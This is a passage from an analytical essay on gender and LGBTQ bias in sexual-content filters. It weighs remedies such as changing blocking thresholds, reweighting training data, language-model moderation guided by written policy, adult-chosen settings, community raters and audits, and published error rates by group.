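The higher threshold stops the filter from flagging 29,700 harmless images, five sixths of them pictures of women. The company could truthfully say it had cut the gap by two thirds, even though the filter is still three times as likely to flag a harmless picture of a woman as one of a man.

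The higher threshold also misses 700 more explicit images, one for every 42 harmless images it spares. Many people would accept that if the 700 were ordinary pornography, but far fewer would if some were pictures that former boyfriends had posted for revenge. The ratio depends on how common explicit images are. If they made up 10% of uploads and the error rates stayed the same, the higher threshold would miss 7,000 more of them and spare 27,000 harmless images, fewer than four for each extra miss. Private Detector, the most lenient filter in the audit of paintings, showed the same trade-off.

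Human reviewers can ease this trade-off by checking only the images that score between the two thresholds. The example has 30,400 such images, which would take about 170 hours to review at 20 seconds each.

The company could instead set a higher blocking threshold for pictures of women than for pictures of men, so that the two blocking rates matched. The filter would then have to classify each person by sex, which the Oversight Board criticized in Meta's nipple rule. It would probably also miss more explicit pictures of women, who are the usual victims of non-consensual sharing.

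### Changing the training data

A new threshold doesn't change the scores, but retraining the classifier on better-balanced examples can. Equal numbers of women and men are not enough. If a training set has 10,000 pictures of each, and 8,000 of the pictures of women are explicit but only 2,000 of the pictures of men are, a classifier can do well by treating a woman's face as a sign of explicit content.

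One common correction gives each picture the weight

w = P(group) × P(class) / P(group and class),

where the class is "explicit" or "harmless". A harmless picture of a woman gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5, and an explicit one gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. The 2,000 harmless pictures and the 8,000 explicit ones then count as 5,000 each, so a woman's presence no longer predicts anything. (OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 had a different aim, which was to make up for pictures that its filters had removed.)

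*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on thousands of simulated datasets, with medical diagnosis in mind. When 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority were true cases, reweighting made the models miss 6 percentage points more of the minority's cases. About three quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from these new misses, not from better results for the majority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the extra misses.

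In medicine, flagging fewer people in a high-risk group is harmful. For a company whose filter over-blocks pictures of women, flagging fewer of those pictures would be partly welcome. But some of the pictures the filter stopped flagging would be explicit, and the company would have to count the explicit pictures it missed in each group to know how many.

The best evidence for balanced data comes from a different task, guessing people's gender from their faces. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru (2025) built a collection of faces balanced across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Training on it cut the largest gap between racial groups by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. But models that Bahiru trained on the two most balanced of five older collections still misjudged women's faces more often than men's.

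Balancing usually requires someone to label every picture by group. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a way to avoid some of this work by balancing on the model's own guesses. This method cut the gap between women and men by 44% and raised accuracy. For nudity filters, the guesses would be least reliable for trans and non-binary people, whom no audit has yet covered.

New training data may also help only with pictures that resemble it. Riccio and colleagues trained their three classifiers further on nudes from WikiArt and pornography from Reddit. Afterwards, all three sorted more than 95% of similar pictures correctly. On contemporary works that social media companies had removed, one classifier improved by 5.7 percentage points, one hardly changed, and Private Detector fell from 78.5% to 57.9%, a drop that testing only on WikiArt would have missed.

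### Written policies and context

A company can also replace the classifier with a model that reads its written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the Bluesky study from September 2026, compared this approach with showing models past decisions. The researchers gave each model either the full policy, about 3,000 words, or ten typical examples of each kind of forbidden post and ten safe posts. These are the results for a random sample of 1,000 posts, covering rudeness, threats and other harms as well as sex:

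| System | Flagged posts that broke a rule | Rule-breaking posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, written policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 53% | 67% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6, written policy | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 27% | 88% | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule, so a difference of 0.01 isn't meaningful. Giving the model examples cost 2.7 times as much as giving it the policy with Gemini, and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, because the model has to process the example pictures again for every post. Gemini cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts, which would come to about $12,000 for a million uploads.

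Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in this sample, but it missed most of the posts it should have flagged. Gemini caught far more of them, but almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless.

Llama Guard's results are the clearest sign that a written policy can reduce over-blocking. Using its own categories, it flagged 15.3% of 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and charities, but it flagged only 4.5% with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard flagged 2.0%.

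None of this shows that the remaining mistakes affect everyone equally, because the researchers did not compare groups. Charities' posts are also an easier test than a drag performer's. An exception for surgery scars, for example, may have little effect if the model doesn't apply it. When the researchers asked models which rules they had relied on, one open model, Gemma 4, never cited half of the 177 rules, though some of those may not have applied.

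A model that follows its instructions well will also enforce any unequal part of them, such as Hive's stricter treatment of women's nipples.

Riccio and colleagues tried another way of supplying context, using CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". This filter passed 84.7% of the art that platforms had removed, compared with 52% to 79% for the three ordinary classifiers. But it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, while the two stricter classifiers caught about 95%. Most of the pornographic pictures it missed showed women in refined poses and lighting. The filter therefore seems to have learned to recognise polished photography, which favours a professional photographer over a woman with a phone. It also had no information about who had posted the picture or why.

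### Settings that adults choose

A platform could avoid some disputes by letting each adult choose whether to hide nudity, blur it or see it. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue that harm varies too much between people for any common boundary to fit. One interviewee could not bear pregnancy announcements after a miscarriage, and another, recovering from binge eating, wanted to avoid pictures of food. They built a browser extension that lets users describe what distresses them, then blurs, repaints or rewrites only that part of a post. People who tried it felt safer and more in control. The study was not about sexual content, but its argument applies there at least as well.

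Letting users choose what they see still depends on a classifier. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that on services such as Bluesky and Mastodon, users pick from presets while someone else defines the categories and thresholds. If the "adult" label is wrongly applied to a picture of two men kissing, a user who hides adult content won't see that picture or know it exists. If nudity is hidden by default and only one adult in ten turns it on, an artist whose work is mislabeled loses nine tenths of the audience, much as they would if the work were downranked. A viewer's choice also can't replace the consent of a person in the picture.

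The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy, because a platform that offers such settings only to adults has to check ages. An identity document or a face scan can link a person to an interest in sexual material. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026), a set of recommendations for AI companies, notes that more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships and that a government with access to AI companies' data could use it to arrest people. GLAAD is writing about personal data in general, but a list of verified adults who chose to see gay erotica would be especially dangerous. A separate company could lower the risk by confirming that someone is over 18 without passing on a name, though the platform would still have a record of the setting. People who are afraid to identify themselves would keep the strict filter, and in hostile countries many of them would be gay.

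### Raters and auditors from affected communities

A rater who knows what drag is, or what a chest looks like after surgery, can correct a label before a classifier learns it. One such rater on a panel of five would usually be outvoted, so a company could instead have a second panel, drawn from the community concerned, review any picture that splits the first panel three to two. In the earlier example of traditional dress, five random raters would split that way about 54% of the time, so the picture would not reach the second panel in nearly half of cases. Members of a community also disagree among themselves, and no study described here has measured how much raters with this knowledge reduce over-blocking.

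Annotation work can harm the people who do it. In *Queering the Audits*, workshop participants worried that queer annotators on hate-speech projects spend their days reading abuse aimed at people like themselves, often for low pay. In a country that criminalises homosexuality, an annotator takes a serious risk by telling an employer why the work is distressing.

The workshop was an attempt at another remedy, an audit by community members. Queer in AI, a network of researchers, published the results in November 2026. Sixteen participants formed four groups, and one group of four took content moderation. Each group had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet about possible harms at each stage of a system's development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. The moderation group thought the first stage, where someone defines "sexually explicit", mattered most. It also argued that creators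 censor themselves when they can't see the criteria, as Eric Julber did for *ONE*. The group asked for a way to report wrong flags and get a timely answer.

These are sensible points about a hypothetical filter, but weak evidence about any real one. All the participants came from one conference and had technical or policy backgrounds in AI, so they don't represent ordinary users. The organisers acknowledge that their worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They also didn't run a technical audit of the same system, so they can't show that their method finds harms that error rates would miss. They call it a proof of concept, which seems right. Such a workshop takes few resources and can help decide what to measure, such as the false positive rate for drag performers, but it doesn't replace the measurement.

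### Publishing error rates by group

If platforms published their error rates for each group, outsiders could check whether any of these remedies had worked. The figures would have to include sexual content the filter missed, or a company could improve its record just by raising the threshold for blocking.

Auditing a filter's effect on small groups takes a lot of human checking. To have a good chance of telling a false positive rate of 3% from one of 1%, an auditor needs about 800 harmless images from each group, all checked by people. If a group posts 1% of the images, a random sample would need about 80,000 images to include 800 from that group. An auditor can avoid most of that work by sampling the group's members directly, but must then know who they are.

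Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* describes the underlying problem as how to achieve fairness while keeping data private. GLAAD wants companies not to infer users' sexual orientation and to use such information only if people opt in, but also to give independent researchers access to data. An audit of volunteers could satisfy both requests, but it would leave out people who are afraid of being found out, and their experience of the filter may be different.

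A company that publishes audit results also risks lawsuits and bad press if they show unequal blocking. A competitor that never measures its blocking avoids both, so voluntary audits are likely to remain rare unless a law requires all companies to publish results.

### Whose standard should win

However good the engineering, companies still have to choose which rule to enforce. One option is a single worldwide rule based on human rights. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research towards guidance of this kind for the whole technology industry. A worldwide standard can protect a gay user whose neighbours would ban everything he posts. But human rights principles don't specify how much of a breast a picture may show, and companies may still write the rule to suit their strictest markets. A mistake in the rule would also spread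 widely. GLAAD warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which thousands of apps depend on models from a few companies and inherit the same errors.

Local rules would spare people in permissive countries from the standards of strict ones. But they could also give a hostile majority control over what a minority can see, as in Camdenton's schools. In a country where gay relationships are a crime, a local rule might class a gay couple's wedding photograph as indecent.

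A reasonable compromise between the two positions would be for a company to let countries vary how explicit a picture may be, but not let them treat a picture differently because of the sex of the people in it. Some governments would refuse this, and the company would then have to obey their rules, leave the country or risk punishment.

Letting users choose what to filter works well when the viewers and the people pictured are all consenting adults. Someone else still has to decide what children may see and what counts as consent, and to define the categories users choose from.

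The remaining option is to write the rules with the people they affect. GLAAD, which sums up its approach as "Moderate hate, not identity", asks companies to keep up with new slurs and organised mass reporting without suppressing words for gay and trans people. It also asks them to have trained people make the final decision where harm is possible, and to consult outside experts early and pay them. Many LGBTQ people seem to want both less harassment and less biased moderation. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about AI bias in moderation, and 65% thought AI could help to reduce harassment.

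Conservatives object that this is a double standard. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* complains that GLAAD wants companies to censor homophobic speech while leaving gay expression alone, and quotes GLAAD's chief executive as saying "Neutrality is no longer an option". The article also criticizes GLAAD's evidence, which includes a study of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and anonymous Reddit posts about a chatbot that leave out the user's prompts. Those criticisms are fair, but they concern hateful chatbot output and are irrelevant to whether sexual content filters treat people equally.

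The objection about neutrality is stronger against GLAAD's proposals on hate than against those on over-blocking. Deciding which remarks about gay people are hateful means judging opinions, and people disagree about where to draw the line. Requiring a filter to treat two men kissing the same as a man and a woman kissing is a demand for neutrality. A company can accept the proposals on over-blocking without accepting those on hate, and GLAAD makes its case harder to argue by dismissing neutrality altogether.

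It is also unclear who counts as an affected group. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes that the problems extend to other minorities and "groups in political disfavor", which in some places would include conservative Christians. Consulting such groups can reveal mistakes a company would otherwise overlook, but letting one group dictate the rule is riskier. For example, Collective Shout's campaign on behalf of women and girls also caused gay and transgender developers to lose their place in Itch.io's search.
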